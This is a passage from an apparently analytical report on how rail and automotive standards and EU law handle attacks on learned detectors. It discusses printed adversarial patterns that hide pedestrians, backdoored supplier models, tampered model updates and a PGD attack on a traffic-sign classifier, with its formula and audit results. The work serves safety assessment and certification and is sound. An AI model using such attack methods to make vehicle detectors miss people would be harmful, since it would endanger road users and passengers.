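But the certificate applies to the design, so an operator could still weaken an individual train by installing an insecure modem or leaving a default password unchanged. The article also doesn't give a security level for any part of the train. These levels range from 1, which means withstanding a careless employee, to 4, which means withstanding a foreign intelligence service. A buyer would need to know which parts of the standard the auditors applied, which levels each zone achieved and which threats the analysis included. Feistle and colleagues argue that the security of vehicles from different manufacturers can't be compared without a common list of threats.

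The report does not mention a learned component. Even if the blueprint included one, an audit under IEC 62443 would mainly cover the computer it runs on, the people with access to it and how updates are delivered. The audit would not measure how often a printed pattern fools the model, so the certificate is good evidence about intrusion but provides almost none about evasion.

### Does the software standard forbid AI?

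EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), sets out how to develop software for trains and signalling. The two main publications from the safe.trAIn project differ on how the standard treats AI. Meller and colleagues, whose project reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources, write that EN 50716 expressly recommends against using AI. Zeller and Schnitzer write that it only describes the challenges of AI "on an abstract level" in Annex C.

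Both are right, because they refer to different parts of the standard. Annex A is binding, while Annex C only offers guidance. The tables in Annex A rate techniques for each level of software integrity. Entry 13 of Table A.3, on software architecture, is artificial intelligence and machine learning. It has a dash for basic integrity, the lowest level, meaning no recommendation either way, and is rated NR, "not recommended", for SIL 1 to SIL 4.

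By convention, a developer who uses a technique rated NR in these railway standards has to justify the choice in writing. The software company Critical Software interprets Table A.3 as prohibiting AI in the software architecture at any SIL, which seems too strong. In practice, the difference between an NR rating and a prohibition may be small, because an assessor will want a very good reason for ignoring the recommendation. The safe.trAIn partners therefore built their argument on EN 50129, the railway standard for safety cases, and supplemented it with newer methods for AI.

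In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to *Railway Applications* that was meant to clear up misunderstandings about AI. The draft adds no technical requirements, and much of its guidance concerns AI tools that help developers write code, tests and documents. It also supports the milder interpretation of Table A.3, since it explains what developers must do if they use machine learning for a function with a SIL. They must develop the model's software and the training algorithm according to the standard, then find additional ways to ensure the integrity of the trained result.

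The draft lists four challenges for machine learning in software architecture and states that "it is not yet possible to be confident that they can be solved". Developers have to:

- collect training data that are complete and accurate enough
- verify trained software whose structure they can't analyse
- validate that the model has learned the correct function
- deal with adversarial attacks and with the model's lack of causal understanding

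This statement is unusually frank for a railway standard, but it appears in the guidance and comes with no test that a detector must pass.

EN 50716 was not intended as a security standard, and its 2022 draft, CENELEC's *Cross-functional Software Standard for Railways*, refers developers to IT security standards for protection against attacks. They will probably turn to IEC 62443, which covers zones and signatures but contains little about adversarial patterns.

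### The AI Act reaches trains indirectly

Unlike the railway standards, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model fail, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

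A printed pattern that hides a person is clearly a designed input. It is less clear whether an ordinary object that the network never learned counts as one, because nobody designed it to cause an error, but an attacker who chooses such an object is still exploiting a flaw in the model.

CEN-CENELEC is preparing a European standard to support this duty. The draft, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), went out for comment in May 2026. For each type of attack, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. Separate clauses cover acceptance criteria and adversarial testing, including how much the tester should assume the attacker knows.

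The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so it would complement IEC 62443. A developer could protect the detector's computer under IEC 62443 and test the model under the draft. CEN-CENELEC warns that the measures cannot guarantee protection against every attack. It also permits alternatives where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, provided the developer justifies them. If developers use this exception generously, they could meet the standard with little more than a well-written explanation.

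Article 15 does not apply directly to trains, however. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists existing EU product laws, including those on rail interoperability, motor vehicles and civil aviation. These sectors already have their own authorities and approval procedures, and lawmakers did not want to add a second procedure. Only a few of the Act's articles therefore apply to products covered by Section B, mainly those that classify the systems and amend the sector laws.

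To be approved, trains must meet the technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs) set by the European Commission. The amendment for rail requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components under the rail directive. Manufacturers have a binding duty only once such a rule exists. "Take into account" also gives the Commission some freedom to adapt or weaken the requirements. The amendment doesn't cover metros and trams because they are outside the rail directive.

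The Act amends the laws on cars and aircraft in the same way. The aviation entry in Annex I, as adopted in 2024, covers only unmanned aircraft and their equipment.

The 2026 Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the *National Law Review*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028. The Commission's Omnibus proposal kept the separate route for Section B, and a new date for Article 15 doesn't make that article directly binding on a train manufacturer.

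Meller and colleagues call the Act highly relevant and write that its requirements must feed directly into the development and approval of such systems. This overstates current law, but it is sensible advice for a developer, since a train designed today may need approval after the TSIs have changed.

Railway experts are working on the TSIs, and Aldegunde told Help Net Security that working groups want to adopt technical cybersecurity documents as building blocks for them. He was speaking about railway cybersecurity in general, so the TSIs could well end up requiring compliance with IEC 62443 or its railway successor without addressing the deception of a learned detector.

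### The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements and has no general exemption for trains. It does exempt vehicles and parts covered by the EU's general safety regulation for motor vehicles, products certified under EU aviation law, and marine equipment. Car manufacturers must instead follow separate cybersecurity rules as part of type approval.

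Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess a product's security risks, deliver it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates for a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use it. The support period must normally last at least five years, but a train can run for more than 30. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours of learning about them.

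It isn't clear whether a pattern that hides people from a detector counts as an exploitable vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act's definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include it, and its recitals mention adversarial attacks on AI systems. If authorities decide that it counts, the Act could put pressure on train manufacturers before any revised TSI does. The rail industry can't rely on that yet because, according to Aldegunde, there is still no consensus on the expert guidance for implementing the Act.

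Fast updates also conflict with safety approval. According to the 2022 draft of EN 50716, security threats call for quick software updates, while safety software needs thorough development, testing and approval before any change. The conflict is worse for a learned detector, because the fix may involve retraining it, and the retrained detector needs its own safety evidence. Aldegunde suggests that operators without a usable update should use measures such as separating networks, monitoring or restricting operations. For a detector with a known weakness, the restriction might be a lower speed limit, which would at least give the train another chance to detect a person at short range.

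NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, applies to organisations. It covers railway companies and infrastructure managers, generally if they are at least medium-sized, and manufacturers of trains, cars and aircraft. They must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. NIS2 can require a railway to control access to its maintenance laptops, but it doesn't set a standard for the detector.

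| | Trains | Cars | Aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Through later rail rules | Through later type-approval rules | Through later aviation rules |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Applies | Exempt if covered by the general safety regulation | Exempt if certified under EU aviation law |
| NIS2 | Operators, infrastructure managers and manufacturers | Manufacturers | Airlines, airports and manufacturers |

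Reporting duties only help if somebody recognises the attack. EPSF describes feedback from operation as the second pillar of railway safety after authorisation, and French rail operators report more than 20,000 safety events a year. If a driverless train hits a person who was carrying an adversarial pattern, the first report will probably describe an ordinary accident. To identify the attack, investigators would need the original camera images and the exact version of the model to rerun the detector with and without the pattern. EPSF's note calls for learned subsystems to be reproducible and auditable, but only as a starting point for debate.

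## Threat analysis and type approval of cars

Carmakers, unlike train manufacturers, have to pass a security check before they can sell a new model in the EU. UNECE, the UN commission whose vehicle rules apply in Europe and many other countries, sets out this check in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), usually called R155. R155 dates from 2020, and the current text includes amendments up to January 2025. It covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one electronic control unit (ECU), a small computer that runs a function such as braking.

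### Approving the maker, then the car

The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find, rate and reduce security risks. The system has to cover each type of car from development and production until the last car of that type is off the road. It also has to cover suppliers and attacks on cars already sold. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier.

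The manufacturer then applies for approval of each vehicle type, meaning cars that share the same essential electronics and external interfaces. It submits its risk assessment, the protective measures it chose and the results of its own tests. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) uses separate application forms and reports for the company audit and the vehicle approval.

An approval authority, such as the KBA in Germany, issues the certificate and the approval. It can appoint a testing organisation, called a technical service, to do the checking. This is often one of the TÜVs or a similar company. The authority or the technical service must also test a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, to verify that the documented measures are in place.

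Technical services test only a sample of the measures, concentrating on risks that the manufacturer's assessment rated as high. The manufacturer's ratings therefore influence what they test. If it rates deceptive roadside patterns as a low risk, the technical service may never test the car against them.

The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has ignored a threat on the regulation's list, left an identified risk without proportionate protection, or tested too little. Authorities must also upload their assessment methods and approvals to a shared database, where other authorities can challenge them. This should make it harder for a manufacturer to shop around for a lenient authority, but authorities still lack an agreed test method.

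### What the threat list leaves out

Annex 5 of R155 lists about 30 threats, with almost 70 examples. The threats fall into seven groups: back-end servers, communication channels, software updates, human mistakes, external connections, the vehicle's data and code, and weaknesses such as poor encryption. Most of the examples describe somebody getting into a computer or a network.

The list doesn't mention poisoned training data or adversarial patterns. The table matches attacks on a learned detector with the closest entries.

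| Attack | Closest entry in Annex 5 | Measure linked to that entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tampered model update | Software manipulated before an intact update process | Secure update procedures |
| Backdoor in a supplier's model | Hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | Good practice in development |
| False satellite position | Spoofed satellite messages | Verifying that messages are authentic |
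| Laser aimed at a lidar | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Controls on systems with remote access |
| Printed pattern at the roadside | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Preventing and detecting unauthorised access |

The later entries fit less well. The annex's example for the last one is holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor, which makes the sensor give a false reading. But a camera filming a printed pattern correctly records what is there, and there is no unauthorised access to prevent. In the entries on falsified driving data, UNECE suggests comparing data from different sources, which is more useful here.

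In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (2023), Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues from the BSI, the car supplier ZF and the testing company TÜVIT wrote that R155 does not consider AI-related aspects. That is true of its list of threats, but the regulation also requires manufacturers to assess "any other relevant risk" and to find another measure if the listed one isn't sufficient. Researchers have been publishing attacks on road-sign recognition since at least 2018, so it would be hard to argue in 2026 that such attacks are irrelevant to a car that reads signs. However, the regulation doesn't indicate how much testing against them is enough.

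Adding learned models to the list would not require a new regulation. In 2023 the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, voted 35 to none to improve the explanations and examples for spoofing (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2023). Amendments discussed since then deal with other matters, such as vehicles built in several stages.

### A threat analysis for a pedestrian detector

R155 requires a risk assessment but does not prescribe a method. The usual choice is the 2021 standard ISO/SAE 21434. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely to this standard. The standard's central procedure is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA).

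Suppose the car has a learned pedestrian detector whose output can trigger the brakes. The analysts first identify the assets, the things that need protecting, and whether confidentiality, integrity or availability matters for each. The detector's list of pedestrians and its model file are two such assets, and both need integrity.

They next describe a damage scenario, the harm that follows if an asset loses that property. Here the car fails to brake for a person on a crossing. A threat scenario then states what causes the loss, and an attack path sets out the steps the attacker would take. Two attacks could lead to the same damage:

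- **Roadside pattern.** The attacker tunes a printed pattern on publicly available networks, tries it on a rented car of the right model, and puts it up behind a crossing. It keeps the detector from recognising people who stand in front of it.
- **Tampered update.** The attacker breaks into the supplier's network, reaches the server where the software is built, and replaces the model before the manufacturer signs it. The cars install the update because the signature is genuine.

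The analysts rate the impact on road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe, considering safety, money, vehicle operation and privacy. Both attacks are severe because either could kill somebody.

The next step is to rate how feasible each attack is. An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 gives an example point scale, adapted from the method laboratories use to evaluate security products. Harder attacks get more points.

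| Factor | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

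A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. In the standard's example matrix, these ratings correspond to risk values of 5, 4, 3 and 2 when the impact is severe. The lowest possible risk value is 1.

The ratings for the two attacks might look like this. They are illustrative, and another analyst could defend different ones.

| Factor | Roadside pattern | Tampered update |
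| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | Up to 6 months: 17 | Up to 6 months: 17 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 24 | 42 |
| Feasibility | Low | Very low |
| Risk value | 3 | 2 |

Finally, the manufacturer decides how to treat each risk. It can avoid the risk by dropping the function, reduce the risk, share it with a supplier or insurer, or retain it and explain why. To reduce the risk from a tampered update, it could require two people to approve each model, rebuild the file on a separate computer and check that the results match, and send updates to a few hundred cars before the rest. To reduce the risk from the pattern, it could let radar or lidar trigger the brakes even when the camera network detects nobody, although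 this would cause more unnecessary stops.

The tampered update gets a lower risk value than the pattern, although it could affect every car of that type on the same day and the pattern affects only cars at one crossing. The standard's example scale for safety measures how badly a person is hurt, regardless of how many people are hurt. A manufacturer may use its own scale, and probably should for fleet-wide updates.

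### Three weeks or five

The roadside rating depends heavily on a guess about how long the attacker needs to find a pattern that works. If it takes five weeks, elapsed time scores 17 and the total is 24. If it takes three weeks, elapsed time scores 4 and the total is 11, which raises feasibility from low to high and the risk value from 3 to 5.

Nobody can estimate the time that precisely. In the parking-deck tests, two sticker patterns worked every time but most never worked, so an attacker might find a working pattern on the first afternoon or never find one. The scale measures the effort an attack takes but not its chance of success, which is the biggest unknown for an adversarial pattern.

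The rating also becomes outdated. If somebody publishes a file with a pattern that works on this model of car, anyone can print it within a week, without any expertise. Elapsed time then scores 1 and expertise 0, and the total drops from 24 to 2, although the car has not changed. Ratings for conventional vulnerabilities also drop when somebody publishes the tools to exploit them, but a manufacturer can usually patch those vulnerabilities. Retraining the detector against one published pattern may leave it open to the next.

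In principle, R155 covers the ageing of protective measures. Manufacturers have to keep their risk assessments current, watch for new attacks and report to the authority at least once a year, confirming that their protective measures still work. To confirm this for a detector, the manufacturer would have to test it against newly published attacks every year. R155 doesn't explicitly require these tests, and a report that only covers attempted intrusions could easily pass.

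A more basic difficulty is that a staged scene breaches no access control. In ISO/SAE 21434, the window of opportunity describes how easily an attacker can access the vehicle, remotely or physically. Someone who displays a printed pattern does neither, so the table's rating of "easy" stretches the definition. R155 defines cybersecurity as protection of vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A manufacturer who wanted to leave the pattern out could argue that it is not a cyber threat. The text doesn't rule out this reading, though it seems a poor one, since the pattern exists only to make an electronic component fail.

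Manufacturers must also be able to analyse attempted and successful attacks from vehicle data. As with trains, a log of network messages would not show the pattern, so the data would have to include camera images.

Wallace Ruiz of the German testing company DEKRA argues in his presentation *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem* that manufacturers need to adapt their threat analyses and test methods to AI. In his draft of a testable requirement, adversarial patterns of a specified type that change the input by no more than a specified amount must not push the error rate above a specified value. How hard the tester tries depends on the certification level. At level 2 of SESIP, the scheme he uses, random changes and public tools are enough. Level 3 requires state-of-the-art attacks built for the particular application, and levels 4 and 5 require formal or semi-formal arguments that the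 model is robust.

This would improve the analysis by replacing the guess about feasibility with a measurement, but the three values are still blank, and filling them in is the difficult part. A limit on small changes to the image would leave out a printed patch, as it did in the certificates that KI-LOK examined. The upper levels also assume proofs that researchers can't yet provide for large detectors. Ruiz himself lists a catalogue of attack methods for AI among the things still missing.

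### AI tools and the expertise factor

Expertise counts for at most 8 points in the scale, and AI models may be making it easier to obtain. Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, are relevant to the tampered update. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend on its hacking tasks.

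That trend doesn't show how far a beginner would get against a real supplier with a model's help. But if models keep improving, a rating of "several experts" may overstate the expertise an attack will require over the next 15 years, during which the manufacturer has to withstand it.

Changing the expertise rating alone has little effect. If the tampered update needs one proficient person instead of several experts, its total falls from 42 to 37, and feasibility is still very low. If the AI tool also cuts the work from several months to less than one, the total falls to 24, feasibility rises to low and the risk value rises from 2 to 3. If the tool also finds an easier way into the supplier's network, the window of opportunity becomes moderate, the total falls to 18 and the risk value rises to 4. Manufacturers who want to account for AI tools should therefore look at the time ratings first.

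None of this evidence is about perception. The institute tested attacks on software and networks, and being good at those does not imply being able to design a pattern that fools an unknown camera network on a wet evening. An AI assistant could help with the programming. If that reduced the expertise needed for the roadside pattern from expert to proficient, the total would drop from 24 to 21, and the feasibility rating would still be low. It is uncertain whether the pattern would transfer to the car, and finding out takes time, printed patterns and a car. Analysts should rate the two kinds of attack separately and change the roadside rating only when someone has tested AI-designed patterns on real vehicles.

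The 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434 predates all these tools. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so this one came due for review in 2026. The standard would benefit from guidance on how often to repeat feasibility ratings and from a version of the window of opportunity factor that works for staged scenes.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Safety engineers in the car industry have their own document on machine learning, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation.

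Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer derives safety requirements for the AI system from those for the whole vehicle. It must then specify and check the training data, choose an architecture that limits the effect of errors, test the trained model, analyse how it could fail, and monitor it after the cars are sold. An assurance argument combines the results, much like the safety case in safe.trAIn.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers dangerous behaviour caused by insufficient outputs of the AI, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It does not list attacks as a cause, so a developer would turn to ISO/SAE 21434 for them. Ruiz includes ISO/PAS 8800 among the relevant standards for AI cybersecurity, although it has no method for dealing with attacks.

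A pattern can hide a pedestrian from the model only because the model's output is insufficient in some situations. A safety engineer who learns of such a pattern could treat it like low sun or a reflective shop window, as a condition that triggers a known weakness. The engineer would then have to reduce the weakness whether or not the security team considered the attack feasible. As with trains, the engineer couldn't use this approach to estimate how often attacks will occur.

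### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 voted for two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Both texts have the same technical basis. One is a UN regulation, expected to become No. 185, under which countries recognise each other's type approvals. The other is a global technical regulation for countries that prefer to write the requirements into their own law, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

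Regulation 185 is not yet in force, although several reports describe it as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, so the earliest it can be adopted is the end of January 2027. In the meantime, the EU has its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

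The new regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is probably the right choice for vehicles that must handle countless situations, but it means the regulation sets no pass mark for resistance to adversarial patterns.

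The new rules mostly leave security to R155. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, summarises the draft global regulation under six headings, none of which is cybersecurity. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a British proposal from October 2025 for provisions on cybersecurity and software updates. The security company AUTOCRYPT writes in *The UN GTR for ADS* that the global regulation treats cybersecurity as a duty for the vehicle's whole life, consistent with R155 and with R156, the UN regulation on software updates. If so, the gaps in the threat list carry over to driverless cars, which have no driver to notice when the detector misses a person.

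Reporting may have a similar gap. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would widen the guidance on which incidents manufacturers report, from a safety-relevant ECU that has been "compromised" to any cybersecurity threat identified to such an ECU. Manufacturers would then have to report threats before an attacker succeeds. It remains unclear whether a poster counts as a threat to an ECU it never touches.

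An assessor could also address attacks on machine learning through the safety case. According to AUTOCRYPT's summary of the global regulation, an automated car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and must prevent reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries. A competent driver would not overlook a pedestrian because of a printed pattern behind them. Since such attacks have been in the research literature for years, the assessor could fairly call them foreseeable and ask the manufacturer for evidence. The regulation's wording seems to allow this, but nothing obliges the assessor to ask.

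Regulators are also discussing general rules for vehicle AI. The Netherlands has proposed an audited AI management system, in a document that GlobalAutoRegs dates to 22 October 2026. Auditors would examine how a manufacturer handles its data, develops and tests its models, controls changes and monitors the results. Manufacturers would then not need AI tests for individual products or new approvals for model updates. Those who retrain often would welcome this, and they could respond quickly to a published attack. But a retrained detector may have new weaknesses, and under this proposal it could be installed in all of a manufacturer's cars on the road before anyone outside the company had tried to deceive it.

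## AIMobilityAudit: the German security agency's test of learned driving functions

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has paid for two projects to work out how outsiders should test a carmaker's learned software for vulnerability to attack. The first, AIMobilityAuditPrep, drew up 50 requirements for AI systems in vehicles and tried out a few of them on a small model. The BSI published its results in December 2022. The second, AIMobilityAudit, ran until September 2024 and led to a guideline that the BSI submitted to the UN's vehicle regulators in January 2025.

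The AI laboratory of ZF, a large German car parts supplier, carried out the work for BSI, and the testing company TÜVIT was a partner in both projects. Hammerschmidt reported on the launch of the first project in *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*. The partners planned to attack a traffic-sign recognition system in the laboratory, for example by making it read a 60 km/h limit as 120. In the medium term, they wanted to develop a modular technical guideline that could contribute to UN vehicle rules.

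### Fifty requirements

The team started from existing car standards, mainly the functional safety standard ISO 26262. It extracted the requirements relevant to AI, reworded those that were unworkable for learned software, and added new ones where the standards had none. The resulting requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, monitoring and documentation. The team left out privacy and fairness. Some requirements apply to the whole vehicle system and others only to the AI inside it.

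Alagarswamy and colleagues discuss three of the requirements in detail. The table shows where each belongs in the life cycle of a learned function and the origin von Twickel gives for it.

| Life-cycle stage | Requirement | Origin | Type of check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data and training | No. 30: "The training, test and evaluation datasets shall be independent from each other" | New | Documents and code |
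| Checking the trained model | No. 33: "The model's decisions shall be explained" | ISO 26262's comparison of a design model with the finished code | Measurements and documents |
| Testing the whole system | No. 7: "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error" | ISO 26262's stress, robustness and fault injection tests | Measurements |

Requirements on monitoring concern the stage after approval, when the car is on the road, and documentation accompanies every stage.

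The catalogue also rates how strongly it recommends each requirement at the four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. An auditor works out the function's ASIL and selects the requirements that the catalogue highly recommends at that level. All three requirements in the table are highly recommended at every level.

Selecting requirements by ASIL is convenient for carmakers, who already use the levels, but it suits accidents better than attacks. The level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in situations where the failure would matter, and whether the driver could still prevent the harm. A function might get a low ASIL, and so an easier audit, because a dangerous situation seldom arises by itself, even though an attacker can wait for that situation or stage it. Carmakers' existing threat analysis would be a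 better guide for the security requirements.

### Why traffic signs

The team considered ten driving functions for its trial audit and rated each for safety relevance, complexity, ease of attack, resources needed, and how well the results would carry over to other functions. It dropped route planning, driver monitoring and predicting other road users' behaviour because attacks on their AI seemed unrealistic. It also dropped collision avoidance, lane changing, adaptive cruise control and map-based localisation because they needed models that were too large or data that were too scarce. This left lane keeping, road user detection, and an assistant that shows the driver the current traffic signs.

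The team chose the sign assistant, which it rated low for safety relevance, because it was the simplest. BSI had also studied the reliability of traffic-sign classifiers in 2020 with ETH Zürich and the company LatticeFlow. The choice makes sense for a first attempt, but the trial gives little evidence about whether an auditor could audit emergency braking, where a successful attack is more likely to kill someone.

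BSI (2022) describes the project's supplementary results as preparation for practical tests on two use cases. Alagarswamy and colleagues report an audit of the sign assistant only.

### One requirement, from wording to verdict

A real sign assistant first finds the signs in the camera image and then classifies them, but the team tested only the classifier. The team trained ResNet-18, a well-known and fairly small network, on a public collection of photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign. According to von Twickel, the network classified more than 99% of ordinary test images correctly.

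Requirement 7 doesn't specify how to measure performance or what the worst case is, so the auditor has to decide both. The team chose accuracy as the measure, set a threshold of 90%, and tried two worst cases.

| Step | Heavy rain | Deliberate attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Rain obscures the sign | Someone alters the image so that the network misreads it |
| Criterion | Share of signs classified correctly | The same |
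| Test set-up | 2,580 images with artificial rain | 2,580 images altered by the PGD attack |
| Threshold | Above 90% | Above 90% |
| Result | 2,031 correct (78.7%) | 552 correct (21.4%) |
| Verdict | Fail | Fail |

PGD, short for projected gradient descent, is a standard attack for researchers who can see inside the network. It changes the image in many small steps:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α × sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

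Here xₖ is the image after k steps, y is the correct label, and L measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient ∇L shows, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering it would make the answer worse, and the attack moves each value by α in that direction. If the total change exceeds a fixed limit, P reduces it to that limit.

The team set the budget at 0.3 but did not specify how it measured the change, which makes the result hard to interpret. If each colour value could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack could shift it by 76 of the 255 brightness steps, which a person would easily see. If 0.3 was the limit for the L2 norm, and the images were 32 × 32 pixels, an evenly spread change would alter each value by about 1.4 steps, which nobody would notice. The first interpretation is more common, but an undefended network usually gets almost everything wrong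 under such a strong attack. The remaining 21% accuracy therefore suggests that the attack either took few steps or had a smaller budget than that interpretation implies.

In either case the network clearly failed. Chance can't explain the result in the rain, since the margin of error with 2,580 images is only about 1.6 percentage points. The failure was predictable, because the team had trained the network without rainy or otherwise altered images. It still shows why an audit is useful, since a buyer who saw only the 99% would have thought the network was excellent.

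However, accuracy is a poor measure of danger. Reading a 60 km/h limit as 120 counts as one error, the same as reading it as 50. The 2,580 images are also enough for exactly 60 of each of the 43 types of sign. If the team chose them that way, a network could misread every stop sign and every image of three other types, get the rest right, and pass with 90.7%. A network that passes at 90% under attack could still be fooled on up to 258 images, and an attacker needs only one sign. A better criterion would set a separate limit for each dangerous confusion.

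### The two requirements that the network passed

For requirement 30, the auditors checked the documentation and code and found that the developers had split the data into three separate sets before training. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn that images from one video of a scene should stay in the same set, because otherwise the network would be tested on pictures almost identical to those it had learned from. This is a risk with sign data, which often consist of a series of photographs taken as a car drives towards the same sign.

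Independent datasets make the accuracy figure more trustworthy, but they don't protect against poisoning. A network with a backdoor passes both the accuracy test and requirement 30 if the trigger is missing from the test images.

For requirement 33, the team specified that the network should base its decision on the picture on the sign, its colours or its shape. The team then used Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps, on 60 random images of each type of sign. The heat maps consistently highlighted the centre of the image, so the network passed.

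This is weak evidence. The images are cropped around the sign, so the sign is in the centre anyway. The heat map also doesn't show whether the network used the number on the sign or a scratch beside it. A sticker that triggers a backdoor would usually be on the sign too. TÜV Rheinland's assessor in safe.trAIn was also sceptical about heat maps.

### Deriving a test for a new function

In 2023, von Twickel said the second project was meant to audit more complex systems (including some of industrial quality), try out other requirements, check how well existing defences work, and produce a technical guideline for vehicle approval. The result was BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025). *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, a summary by the consultancy ADVISORI, describes the outcome as a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria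 rather than a fixed set of tests.

Alagarswamy and colleagues had already shown how such a process can work, and the guideline presumably refines their approach. For a new function, the auditor would go through these steps:

1. Determine the function's risk level and select the requirements for that level.
2. Fill in whatever a requirement leaves open, such as the measure, the worst case and the threshold, and justify each choice.
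3. Describe the check, which may be a measurement, a review of documents, or both.
4. Carry it out and give a verdict of pass or fail.

The second step takes the most work and expertise. The team judged that requirement 30 is simple to transfer to another function, while requirement 7, the only one of the three that measures resistance to attack, is complex to apply and needs major changes each time.

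The auditor also has to choose which attacks to try. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes its own structure for security audits, which guides this choice by rating each threat on four levels of concreteness. The levels range from theoretical research independent of any vehicle to a weakness that somebody has exploited in practice. The PGD attack on cropped photographs would be near the bottom of that scale, and the stickers that hid a stop sign from a production car would be considerably higher.

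A scale like this helps auditors spend their time on realistic attacks, but it could make them wait too long to test others. heise online's *BSI* (2025) reports that the agency evaluated 107 reports of vulnerabilities and incidents in the car sector from February 2024 to March 2025. Of the 59 that it classified by origin, 46 came from security analyses or research, and exploitation by criminals was still rather rare. An auditor who tested only attacks that criminals had already used would therefore have few to test.

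### The same steps for a train's track detector

BSI's published audit covers only cars, so the figures in the following train example are invented. Suppose an auditor wants to test a learned track detector like the one on the Dutch train, which has to stop for anyone between the rails or within half a metre of them.

For the risk level, railways use safety integrity levels instead of ASILs. If the detector puts the rails in the wrong place, the train may hit somebody, so the auditor would select the worst-case requirement at any level.

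The threat is an attacker who spreads out a printed tarpaulin beside the line. The pattern makes the detector place the rails more than a metre to the left of their true position, so the train treats a person on the track as a bystander.

The criterion is that the estimated position of the rails may be off by at most 0.5 m at a distance of 50 m, which is the distance the train needs to stop from 34 km/h. With an error of that size, anyone standing between the rails is still inside the area for which the train must stop.

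An attack team gets a copy of the model and has a month to design patterns. It prints the 20 best and lays them out on a test track. The team then has the train approach a dummy standing between the rails, once in sunshine, once under cloud and once in rain.

**Threshold.** None of the 60 runs may end with the train reacting too late to stop.

If the estimate is wrong at 50 m but always right by 25 m, the train fails the test at 34 km/h. It could still pass at about 23 km/h, because it can stop within 25 m from that speed.

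A train could pass the test even if some patterns work. If 14% of the patterns the team could design were effective, 20 chosen at random would all fail about 5% of the time. A month of attempts by a skilled team is still much better evidence than a certificate for the train's computer network, because the team has tried to make the train hit a dummy.

The requirement for independent data is harder to meet on a railway. A train passes the same places every day, so a random split would put nearly identical images in both the training and test sets. The auditor might require test images from a section of line that the network has never seen. If the train will run only on the line used for training, testing it there is reasonable, provided that the approval is limited to that line and the auditor repeats the test after the track or its surroundings change.

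### Who sets the threshold

The sign classifier would have passed in the rain if the threshold had been 75%, and under attack as well if it had been 20%, without any change to the wording of the requirement.

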